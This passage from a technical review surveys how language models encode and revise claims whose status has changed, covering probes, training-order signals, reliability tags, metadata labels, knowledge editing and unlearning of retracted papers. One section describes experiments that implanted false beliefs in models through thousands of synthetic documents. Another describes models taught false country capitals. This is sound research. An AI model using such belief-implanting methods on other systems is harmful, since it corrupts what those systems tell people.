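Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. A post that changed holders every four years has a ρ of 0.25, so the estimated chance that it has changed two years after the cutoff is 39%. For facts with at least one earlier change, the formula had an AUROC of 70.9% and the probe 90.5%. For facts with no earlier changes, the probe still reached 77.7%, while the formula did no better than chance. The probe did better on facts that often appear with a date in the training corpus, Dolma. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about a fact's timing beyond how often it changes.

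In another test, the researchers gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions about posts whose holders had changed between those dates. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. Because the questions were identical, their wording can't fully explain the difference. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the probes may account for some of the difference.

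The evidence that this signal is separate from correctness is stronger than the near-right angle between evidence grade and truth in Tayebi Arasteh's study. Besides measuring angles, the researchers who trained the drift probe found that the probes' scores were only weakly correlated. When they removed ten directions that predicted whether the model's answer was correct, the drift probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. However, difference-in-means directions for change and correctness overlapped more, with cosines of up to 0.60 in absolute value. A trained probe can therefore detect change separately from correctness, but the average hidden states of changed and unchanged facts also differ in ways related to error.

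On questions about facts that had changed, a further probe separated wrong answers that named a former office-holder from wrong answers that matched nobody on record, with AUROCs of 89% to 99%. Naming a former office-holder is like citing a superseded guideline, because both were once correct. But training data usually contains a good deal about a former prime minister and nothing that connects an invented name with the post, so this probe may also be measuring recall. A closer test of supersession would compare former office-holders with those still in post at the cutoff, because a model could recall both equally well.

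Models do not necessarily use such signals when they answer. The researchers used the difference between answers that named former office-holders and correct answers about unchanged facts to compute a separate direction. Adding it made the outdated name less likely in all five models. But removing it from Llama 2 changed none of 300 answers, so the model was not relying on it.

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising outdated advice and rejecting it. Models sometimes followed a document in their answers even when they labelled it superseded or uncertain. To test the labelling, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the old and new versions of 87 medical recommendations, one at a time and with dates, and asked whether each was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled every old recommendation superseded, but also 39 of the new ones.

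The drift researchers plan to extend their work to subjects including software interfaces, legislation and medical guidelines. These would be better tests of status than coaches and company owners, because an official body announces the change and the old version remains available. Retraction would be harder to study this way. A probe trained on retractions after the cutoff could learn only which papers looked likely to be retracted, and it could probably identify many of them by their paper-mill style.

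### When the model learned it

A claim's status often depends on which of two events came later. A model that recorded when it learned things might therefore be able to favor a new guideline over an old one. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) looked for such a record by training a model on data in a known order.

They replaced each name in questions and answers about 16,000 famous people with a made-up one, so that the model could not draw on its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, for five epochs (passes through the data) each. Then they asked a new kind of question about each made-up name and recorded the model's hidden states.

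The average hidden states of the six groups fell along a line in the order of training. The lines from four runs with different names and questions were roughly parallel. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data. Adjacent groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones.

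Krasheninnikov and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The probes' accuracy fell to 50% when the model had learned all the groups together from the start. At most token positions, the probes lost little accuracy after the researchers matched the groups on the size of the hidden states or on the model's confidence. The probes could still detect the order after 30 more epochs of training on a mixture of all six groups, although their accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%. Larger models, with up to 8 billion weights, gave similar results.

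The signal mixes recency with familiarity, so it does not simply record when a name first appeared in training. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it toward that end. Names the model had never seen were at the opposite end.

As a result, a retracted claim that people still cite could look recent. If a developer updates a model with articles from 2026, and some of them cite a paper that was retracted in 2020, the update should move that paper towards the recent end. A sound paper from the same year that nobody cites any more would stay where it was. Since retraction roughly halves the number of citations, retracted papers might look slightly older on average, but the signal would be a poor way to tell whether a particular paper had been retracted.

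Repetition would favour the claim over its retraction even if the training text were in random order. On average, the last of *n* documents in a random order comes *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. Of 400 hypothetical documents, the last of the 380 that do not mention the retraction would come 99.7% of the way through training on average, and the last of the 20 that do would come at 95.2%. This gap may be too small to leave a detectable trace, but any trace it left would make the claim seem more recent than its retraction.

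In a further experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every person in both of two training stages, with different questions in each, and tested whether a probe could identify which stage had included a particular question. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The model encoded fairly well when a person had last appeared in training, but only weakly when it had learned each fact about them. A model would need this information about individual facts to work out that a retraction came after a finding, or that one ruling displaced another on the same point.

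Even a perfect record of the order of training would not give the order of official acts. A model can be trained on a 1965 decision that overrules a case before it is trained on the 1920 opinion in that case. The dates in the text would be a better guide, as would an explicit reliability mark on each document.

Researchers can train a model to report the order in which it learned things. In a version of the experiment with two training stages, the model learned to say which stage a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the names left out of this extra training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use this information in ordinary answers.

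The table compares these signals with institutional status.

| Signal | What it shares with status | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | Unreliable findings are a common reason for retraction, and a sentence about status is itself true or false | Any difference between a true finding in a retracted paper and a true finding in a valid one |
| Belief in the model's own answer | Low belief can lead the model to withdraw a statement | An outside body whose decision stands whatever the model's estimate of the truth |
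| Strength of recall | A model must recall a stored status in order to report it | Any difference between an accepted finding and a retracted one that people repeat as often |
| Changeability | An official body can change an item's standing | Any difference between a current answer and one that has been replaced |
| Estimated change since the cutoff | It concerns a particular answer at a particular date | A record that the change took place, or of who made it |
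| Order of learning | Later acts often displace earlier ones | The dates of the acts themselves, and a reliable order for two statements about the same item |

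## Training models to weigh text by a mark of reliability

Researchers can also create a property similar to status and test whether a model learns to use it. They mark some of the training text so that the mark is a good guide to the text's reliability, then test whether the model learns more from new text that carries the mark. If models learn this way, a label such as "RETRACTED:" on a paper could affect how much they learn from it in training, as well as how they answer when the paper is in their prompt.

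### Two tags and a set of aliases

The main experiment of this kind dates from 2023 and was later revised. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) mostly used Pythia 2.8B, a very small model by 2026 standards. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with aliases, which were made-up strings of letters. Some training examples were questions and answers about an alias, such as what "xyz" did for a living. Others, called definitions, linked an alias to a real name. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and so meant nothing to the model at the start.

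In the first stage of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the tags showed which definitions to rely on. Definitions for about 1,000 people had the useful tag and agreed with the questions and answers. For example, if a definition linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers about that alias were true of Cleopatra. Definitions for about 1,000 other people had the useless tag and named the wrong person.

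The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people, with 320 under each of the two tags. Without questions, nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every definition were correct, whichever tag it had.

Suppose that the useful tag is "kelmop", the useless one is "druvit", and the second stage includes these two lines:

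- kelmop vornik Isaac Newton
- druvit taspel Frédéric Chopin

The model then gets six questions about each alias, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Suppose it answers four correctly for Vornik, three for Taspel, and two for an alias it has never seen, where it can still guess some of the answers. The definition would then have added two correct answers for Vornik but only one for Taspel. The second stage measures this difference, averaged over all the aliases.

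The model answered more questions correctly when the definitions had carried the useful tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The training loss was almost the same for both groups of definitions, so the model had not simply memorised one group better.

### How strong the effect is

The paper calls the differences "small but significant" and shows them in graphs, but doesn't give exact numbers. The differences were larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy was lower.

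On that direct question, the model did even better with aliases under a third tag it had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had learned to trust the useful tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain it. But when they trained the model on the data from both stages at once, it did better with the useful tag than with the new one.

In a variation more directly relevant to status, the researchers put the useful tag on some wrong definitions and the useless tag on some correct ones. When each tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it relied more on *wrong* definitions with the useful tag than on *correct* definitions with the useless one. The tags had outweighed the model's other evidence about whether a definition was correct. But they had this influence because they were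 almost always right, and retraction is a less reliable guide to whether a claim is correct.

The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B. Larger models have learned more about famous people, which the task depends on, so the trend doesn't show that they are better at using tags. A weak effect also appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on numbers and in an image classifier, so the effect does not require knowledge from pretraining.

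The effect also depended on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each change to its weights. It weakened as batches grew and effectively disappeared when nearly all the data went into a single batch. General accuracy fell too, so the larger batches may simply have made the model learn less overall.

### What the model keeps of the tag

The model may have learned that one tag means roughly "is" and the other "is not". In a July 2024 post about the paper, Krasheninnikov objects that this would not explain why the tags changed how the model learned, rather than how it read a line in its prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a model only on definitions that used the words "is" and "is not". The model did better with aliases from the "is" definitions when asked for the name behind the alias, but not when asked about the person's life.

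Another possibility is that the model stores both kinds of definition and retrieves only the useful ones when it answers. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states from questions about an alias. The probe could not predict which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition, but it succeeded when the definitions put the alias before the tag.

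The probe's failure suggests that a mark of reliability can affect what a model learns without leaving a readable record. A model could learn a weaker version of a claim without learning why it is weaker, which would fall short of encoding the claim's status separately. However, Dokme and Heck's probes also performed near chance on information that the model was evidently using, so a failed probe is only modest evidence that the model has not encoded the mark.

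The explanation with the most support concerns gradients. The gradient of an example is a vector that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's loss for that example. In plain gradient descent, training on a definition with gradient **g**_d changes the weights by −η**g**_d, where η is the step size. The loss on a related question, whose gradient is **g**_q, then changes by approximately

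ΔL_q ≈ −η (**g**_d · **g**_q)

If **g**_d is (2, 0) and **g**_q is (1, 3), their dot product is 2, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If **g**_q is (0, 3) instead, the dot product is zero, and the model can memorise the definition without answering the question any better.

After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, these gradient products were larger for definitions with the useful tag. The tag therefore seems to determine, during learning, how far an update spreads to related questions. The researchers could not establish why the gradients lined up.

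### Source labels in pretraining

Several teams have since put labels on ordinary web text during pretraining, the first phase of training. Part of the motivation came from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which reports that a model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of its training tokens were junk. Putting a special token before the useful documents helped the model remember them. Facts were "useful" in this experiment if they appeared often, so it did not test credibility.

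Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left these labels out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for the same model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled one. The tests included no labels, so the labels must have changed what the model learned from the text.

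The domain names may have helped without teaching the model which sources to trust. Replacing each one with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents. They leave open whether the model also gives priority to the better groups. It could do so even with random strings, as happened with the random tags on definitions.

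The labels could also affect answers when they were in the prompt. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when each question came after the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, compared with 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 54.7% with no address. This shows that the model had connected addresses with the kind of text found there, but not that it had absorbed less from 4chan during training.

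Labels that rate quality are closer to a mark of reliability. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training, and they raised the average test score only when the prompt included five worked examples. The team also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues found, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

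A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the quality scores had been too coarse. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for models with 1.5 billion weights.

| Label before each document | Possible values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Full web address | Nearly one per document | 47.7% |
| Quality, in whole points | 3 | 46.6% |
| Quality, in tenths of a point | About ten times as many | 47.3% |
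| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in free text | Unlimited | 47.3% |

Retraction status has only two values, so this pattern suggests that labelling it would do little for a model's general performance. The label might still make the model rely less on papers marked as retracted, but none of these benchmarks tests what a model believes about claims that appeared only under a low score.

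Later work comes a little closer to the question of institutional status. *KoCo* (2026) describes labels that place each document within a wider map of knowledge, and reports a gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the prompt includes a reliable source's label. For *MAPLE* (2026), researchers trained 33 models from scratch, with or without the source's address and country, and tested them with and without those labels. This design would suit a study of status because it separates a label's effect during training from its effect in the prompt.

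Such labels are also used to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the type, language, domain and source of each training text in front of it. A developer who already does this could add a field for retraction if a reliable list of retracted papers were available.

### Credible names and explicit disclaimers

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of implicit meta-learning, and it used signs of credibility that people rely on. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody in particular. The model accepted the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened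 acceptance on some tests, but it changed much more of the text than changing the source did.

They then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the content as false. Yet adding disclaimers to the training documents weakened the model's belief only in the most implausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

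A journal's "RETRACTED:" is a weaker warning than that disclaimer, so these results give little reason to expect that the prefix alone would stop a model from absorbing a finding. But they don't refute the experiment with tags, because Slocum and colleagues had no earlier stage in which disclaimers predicted which documents would prove wrong, and 40,000 repetitions of one claim could have hidden a small effect. In one setup, the model did not come to believe the claim. The training text there consisted of conversations in which an instruction called the claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise.

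Models are more sensitive to a claim's source when they read it in a prompt. When documents conflicted, the models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred institutional sources to less credible ones, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

### When the notice comes after the claim

In all these experiments, the mark is attached to the text it describes. A retraction usually reaches a model in a separate document, which may come after the model has learned the finding from the paper and from work that cites it. If a tag works by changing how far an update spreads, a later notice cannot affect updates that have already happened. Selective retrieval would allow a later notice to work, because the model could retrieve it when answering, but the failed probe is evidence against that explanation.

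The tags were also reliable in the sense that they marked which definitions helped the model predict other training text. By this standard, many retracted papers remain useful, because later articles keep repeating their findings without mentioning the retraction. Training on such text could teach a model that findings from papers headed "RETRACTED:" predict other documents well, which is the opposite of the lesson the journal intended.

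Some results should still carry over. In the first stage, a model could combine information from separate documents when they shared an exact name. This should work better for deprecated functions and overruled cases, which are usually cited by name, than for findings that scientists paraphrase. A source's record can also affect what a model learns from its new text. But this effect depends on the source's reputation, not the status of the individual claim, so it would count against a sound paper from a journal with many retractions.

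Word order probably matters too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little or no effect when the alias came after the person's name, which fits other evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model given a paper's title may therefore recall a notice more easily if the notice begins with the title than if it ends with it.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers taught models false capitals for some countries, then continued training on text that left those countries out. The false answers did not fade, and in one set of runs with a Qwen model they rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Training on the correct capitals suppressed them. Training on a replacement guideline could suppress a superseded one in the same way, but a retracted finding usually has no replacement.

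*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that later training erases an earlier fact. Researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model retained the first fact about 8% of the time when the later ones came as repeated statements, and about 46% of the time when they came as varied examples. Retraction notices are repetitive, so a model trained on a batch of them might stop using a finding only because it had forgotten it.

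An experiment on the delayed case would have to rule this out. It could begin with a preparatory stage on invented papers, in which later reviews never rely on a retracted paper, even though new measurements confirm half of the retracted findings. The model could then learn what retraction forbids without learning that it means "false". New papers would follow, in four groups:

| Group | Earlier text | Later text |
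|---|---|---|
| Label on the claim | Unrelated text | The finding, headed "RETRACTED:" |
| Notice first | A retraction notice | The finding, with no label |
| Notice later | The finding, with no label | A retraction notice |
| Neutral notice | The finding, with no label | A notice that the journal has changed the paper's page numbers |

The researchers would ask the model what each paper found, whether the finding is true and whether the journal retracted the paper. They would also have it write a review of the field. The neutral notices control for forgetting and for the traces of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in a separate study.

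If a mark works only when the model is learning the claim, the model would leave labelled papers out of its reviews but treat the "notice later" group like the neutral group. If it also left out the "notice later" papers, while still reporting their findings accurately and rating them true as often as the neutral group's, it would be applying a status it learned after the claim. The "notice first" group would help show whether any failure came from the order of the paper and its notice or from their being separate documents.

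## Editing and unlearning claims whose status has changed

A developer who learns of a retraction or an overruling after training a model can try to change the model's weights directly. Knowledge editing changes the model's answer about one fact, and unlearning aims to remove information from the model. Researchers have tried these methods on amended statutes, deprecated functions and retracted papers, although neither method was designed to record that a claim's status has changed.

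### What an edit writes

Most editing methods treat a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, for instance changing Seattle to Paris.

The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the subject's name until the model usually lost the answer, then restored one hidden state at a time. Among the early steps of the computation, restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the name did the most to recover the answer. The effect came mainly from the feed-forward networks, which process one token at a time, and much less from attention, which moves information between tokens.

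ROME treats one matrix *W* in such a network as a memory that turns keys into values. The key **k**\* is the vector that the network computes at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several short contexts. The value **v**\* is an output that would make the model give the new object, and ROME finds it by optimisation. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + **Λ**(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v**\* − W**k**\*) / ((C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

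The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer computes on ordinary Wikipedia text, and it helps keep the edit from disturbing other memories. If we multiply Ŵ by **k**\*, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly **v**\*. For any other key **k**, the edit changes the output by a multiple of **v**\* − W**k**\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, that multiple is the cosine between **k** and **k**\*. The output for a perpendicular key therefore stays the same, while the output for a key with a cosine of 0.97 receives 97% of the change.

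In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Later methods refined the update, with MEMIT spreading it over several layers and AlphaEdit restricting it to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. But they still write a new object without marking it as a replacement.

### An overruled case as a triple

When the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, federal courts stopped applying *Casey*'s "undue burden" test and began asking only whether an abortion law has a rational basis. The overruling changed the answers to some questions about *Casey* but not others.

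| Question | Answer in 2021 | Answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Which test did *Casey* lay down? | Undue burden | Undue burden |
| Which test did federal courts apply in 2010? | Undue burden | Undue burden |
| Which test do federal courts apply today? | Undue burden | Rational basis |
| Is *Casey* good law? | Yes | No, the Supreme Court overruled it |
| Does a 2015 ruling that rested only on *Casey* support a claim about current law? | Yes | No |

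Replacing "undue burden" with "rational basis" would correct the answer about today's test, but it could make the two historical answers wrong. A developer could instead edit the status, changing (*Casey*, standing, good law) to (*Casey*, standing, overruled). This edit fits the format, but the model would still have to infer that the 2015 ruling can no longer be relied on. A suitable edit would have to preserve the history, record the new status and update the conclusions that depend on it.

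### Keeping the old answer with its dates

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, distinguished correcting a fact that was always wrong from updating one that is no longer current. An update should leave the old answer available for questions about the past. To test whether editing does this, they collected 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive heads of government, and edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After a single ROME edit, GPT-J answered 99.99% of dated questions about the new fact correctly, but only 2.41% of those about the old one. Yin and colleagues had kept only sequences whose old fact GPT-J could already recall, so the edit had made that knowledge inaccessible.

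*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) offers an explanation. When Llama 3 8B was given prompts that named the same subject but different dates, its hidden states at the subject's name were almost identical in the layers that editing methods usually modify, with cosines of at least 0.97. By the calculation above, an edit meant for one date would apply almost fully to the other. If the date comes after the name, the key cannot depend on it at all, because the model reads from left to right. The date affects the answer only later, after attention carries it to the end of the prompt.

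Their method, PRISM Edit, therefore writes a single vector and relies on the model's later layers to turn it into the right answer for each date. It chooses the vector by minimising

L = L_new + 2L_old + 2L_undated + Ω

The first three terms are the losses on a prompt with a recent date, one with an earlier date and an undated one, for which the new answer is correct. Ω penalises side effects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after edits for 1,000 real changes.

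| Method | New answer, recent date | Old answer, earlier date | New answer, no date | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% |
| METO, from *History Matters* | 30.5% | 39.7% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% |

ROME scored zero in every column. It got even the new answers wrong, so the accumulated edits had probably damaged the model. PRISM Edit did best, but it got both answers right for little more than a third of the changes. We would expect 36% (0.592 × 0.608) if its successes on new and old answers were unrelated, so there is little sign that the edit linked the two answers as parts of one history. Most of the changes concern changeable facts, such as who employs someone or holds an office, and in experiments by Fierro and colleagues some models adopted new answers more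 readily for changeable facts than for fixed ones.

Treating facts as dated suits overruling quite well, because an overruled legal test did apply between two dates. Huang and colleagues think the mechanism is probably not unique to time. A similar edit might therefore let a model give one answer after "*Casey* held" and another after "courts now apply", but they did not try this.

Attaching dates to a retracted finding would be a mistake. An editor that dated the claim in the Dias paper would teach a model that lutetium hydride was a superconductor until November 2023. The paper's good standing ended then, so the dates belong to the paper's status, not to the finding.

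### Amended statutes

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether an updated model can tell that something has changed. Annotators from Chinese law schools wrote 180 fictional amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. The researchers used several methods to teach these amendments to four Chinese models with 6 to 13 billion weights, then asked the models true-or-false questions about whether a particular detail of a statute had changed.

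Without any update, the models got 50–62% of these questions right. Among the methods that change weights, only fine-tuning the whole model clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 58–63%. ROME reduced accuracy to zero in three of the four models. Even with the relevant statute in the prompt, the models scored only 58–68%.

After fine-tuning, three of the models could recite 77% to 94% of the amended articles exactly. But when applying the amendments to legal scenarios, they scored 40% to 44%, compared with 37% to 42% before the update. The fine-tuning text contained only the new wording, with no statement that it replaced anything, so to notice a change, a model would have had to remember both versions and compare them.

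The old version of a statute can also remain relevant. *LeKUBE* explains that a court may have to choose between old and new law based on when the events took place and how severe the penalties are. In one comparison, it leaves the models' weights unchanged and lets them search a collection of statutes labelled "previous version of" or "latest version of". The models scored no better on the scenarios than they did without an update, so a correct label in the retrieved text was not enough for them to apply the law.

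### Whether an edit reaches its consequences

Editing one fact in a model can leave related facts in conflict with it. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of changing Alice's father to Carol. The edited model still names Rose as Alice's mother, but under the paper's rule that a father's spouse is the mother, it should now name Carol's spouse, Mary. ChainEdit uses such rules to generate the additional edits. Those edits are reliable only if the rule is, and this one would be wrong for many families.

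Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark measures these effects more broadly. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, AlphaEdit scored 100% on preserving other knowledge but only 21% on logical consequences of the edit. On two tests that required combining the new fact with another one, it scored 48% and 0%.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that divides related facts into those that should change with the edit and those that should stay, and plans for both together. The *Casey* table could supply such a division, with the two historical answers staying and the other three changing. But someone would have to draw one up for every overruled case, because no simple rule can determine whether a later ruling rested only on *Casey*, for example, or had other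 support.

Slocum and colleagues tested more distant consequences of 24 false facts. After teaching their model the false baking temperature, for example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit generally failed to affect such answers. Training on thousands of varied synthetic documents usually succeeded, except with the most implausible claims.

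This training also made a truth probe classify the original fact as false. That would go too far for an overruled case, because it is still true that *Casey* laid down the undue-burden test. A developer could instead train the model on generated documents that describe the old rule, the overruling and its effect on later cases. This may be a more promising way to teach a status than editing a triple, because varying the documents seems to be what makes knowledge generalize, but Slocum and colleagues did not test it.

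### Editing deprecated functions

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editing methods on three small code models. They started from the 145 pairs of functions that Wang and colleagues had collected, and kept only prompts that the model completed with the deprecated function in all three attempts. This left 82 pairs and more than 3,000 edits.

After each edit, they tested whether the model used the replacement in the same code, in a reworded version of that code, and in different code that had also led it to use the old function. They also checked whether its completions of unrelated code stayed the same. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder 3B produced the right function name.

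| Method | Same code | Reworded code | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Forcing the new name | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

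ROME and AlphaEdit did badly because code has no clear subject and relation. Many different programs can lead up to the same call, so no single name can serve as the key. GRACE stores each edit in a separate lookup module, which works only when nearly the same code comes up again. AdaLoRA trains small additional matrices throughout the model's attention layers and changed about half of the unrelated completions. Lin and colleagues avoided much of this damage with AdaLoRA-L, which edits the layers that matter mainly for the target and leaves alone those that matter for all functions.

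The last row shows the earlier repair by Wang and colleagues, in which a program replaces the deprecated name as the model writes. It did best on code not used for the edit, and it doesn't alter the model. When the whole line had to be right, editing did better only on the code used for the edit, where AdaLoRA-L matched the programmer's line in 64% of cases, compared with 23% for the repair. On other code, the figures were 21% and 23%. The edit may therefore have taught the model one particular line more than how to use the new function.

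None of the four tests measures whether the model can identify the old function as deprecated. Always using the replacement improves a model's score, even if it would do so in a project tied to an old version of the library. The unrelated code contained neither function, so the tests also wouldn't show whether a model had lost information about what the old function does.

### No agreed standard for revising beliefs

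Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that better methods alone would not resolve the difficulties, because editing raises the problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its other beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have long studied this problem without settling on a single theory. Suppose we tell a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else, and nobody can say exactly how probable each answer should become.

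Retraction raises the same difficulty, because an edit that records only that a paper was retracted does not determine how probable its finding should now be. Suppose a finding had a 20% chance of being true before a paper reported it, and the reported result was four times as likely if the finding was true as if it was false. The result raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. If the journal then retracts the paper because the authors invented the data, the result is no longer evidence and the probability should return to about 20%. If the reason is instead that the authors had already published the paper elsewhere, the probability should stay at 50%.

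Hase and colleagues also object that the usual edit supplies no source. It might pair "The Space Needle is in" with "London", without indicating who made the claim or why a model should accept it. An edit like this to a claim's status would leave out the institution that conferred the status. They doubt that a few training steps on one sentence would engage any ability to revise beliefs, since ordinary training teaches a model to predict fixed text. They do mention Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with tags as a sign that models may have some such ability.

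To measure how an edit affects related facts, researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial text with built-in dependencies between facts. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. The researchers could therefore calculate the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after each edit. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from those.

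The objection applies only partly to edits of a claim's status. How far a retraction should lower belief in a finding is hard to determine, but a model clearly should no longer cite the retracted paper as support. Researchers could therefore test whether an edited model stops doing so without first solving the problem of belief revision.

### Making a model forget retracted claims

Unlearning instead tries to remove the claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SciUnlearn, which includes 141 claims that GPT-5 extracted from 91 retracted papers. All 91 are in the Dolma training corpus and are listed as retracted by Retraction Watch.

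GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions for each claim. Some were multiple choice, true or false, or fill in the blank, and others asked whether a reason explains an assertion. Paul and colleagues kept the questions that the model OLMo-3-7B could answer and split them into two sets about the same claims. If a model trained to forget one set also fails the other, it may have lost the claims themselves and not just the answers it was trained to forget.

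The training minimises

E_F[log p(a | q)] − λ E_R[log p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer *a* to question *q*. The first average is over the questions to forget (F), so training lowers the probability of their answers. The second is over questions to retain (R), taken from the same papers or from work they cite, and λ sets their weight. Nothing in the formula refers to retraction, and it treats a fabricated result the same as a true one from a paper withdrawn for plagiarism.

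The gradient difference method follows this formula directly. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with its original version and makes smaller updates once an answer has become unlikely. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and training | Set 1 | Set 2 | Claims in cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
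| OLMo, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo, gradient difference on set 1 | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
| OLMo, gradient difference on set 2 | 54.9% | 44.1% | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with a retain set, on set 1 | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with a retain set, on set 2 | 44.4% | 1.8% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

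When OLMo was trained on set 1, its score on that set fell by almost half, but its score on set 2 fell by only six points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the specific questions used in training. The model's loss rose by an average of 3.53 on the training questions and 0.15 on the others, which supports their conclusion.

The reverse run fits their conclusion less well. When OLMo trained on set 2, its score on set 1 dropped from 88% to 55%. Some of the drop may be due to changes in wording, because a score that gives credit for partial matches fell only from 95% to 83%. Some may be general damage, since OLMo also forgot claims from cited papers that it was supposed to retain.

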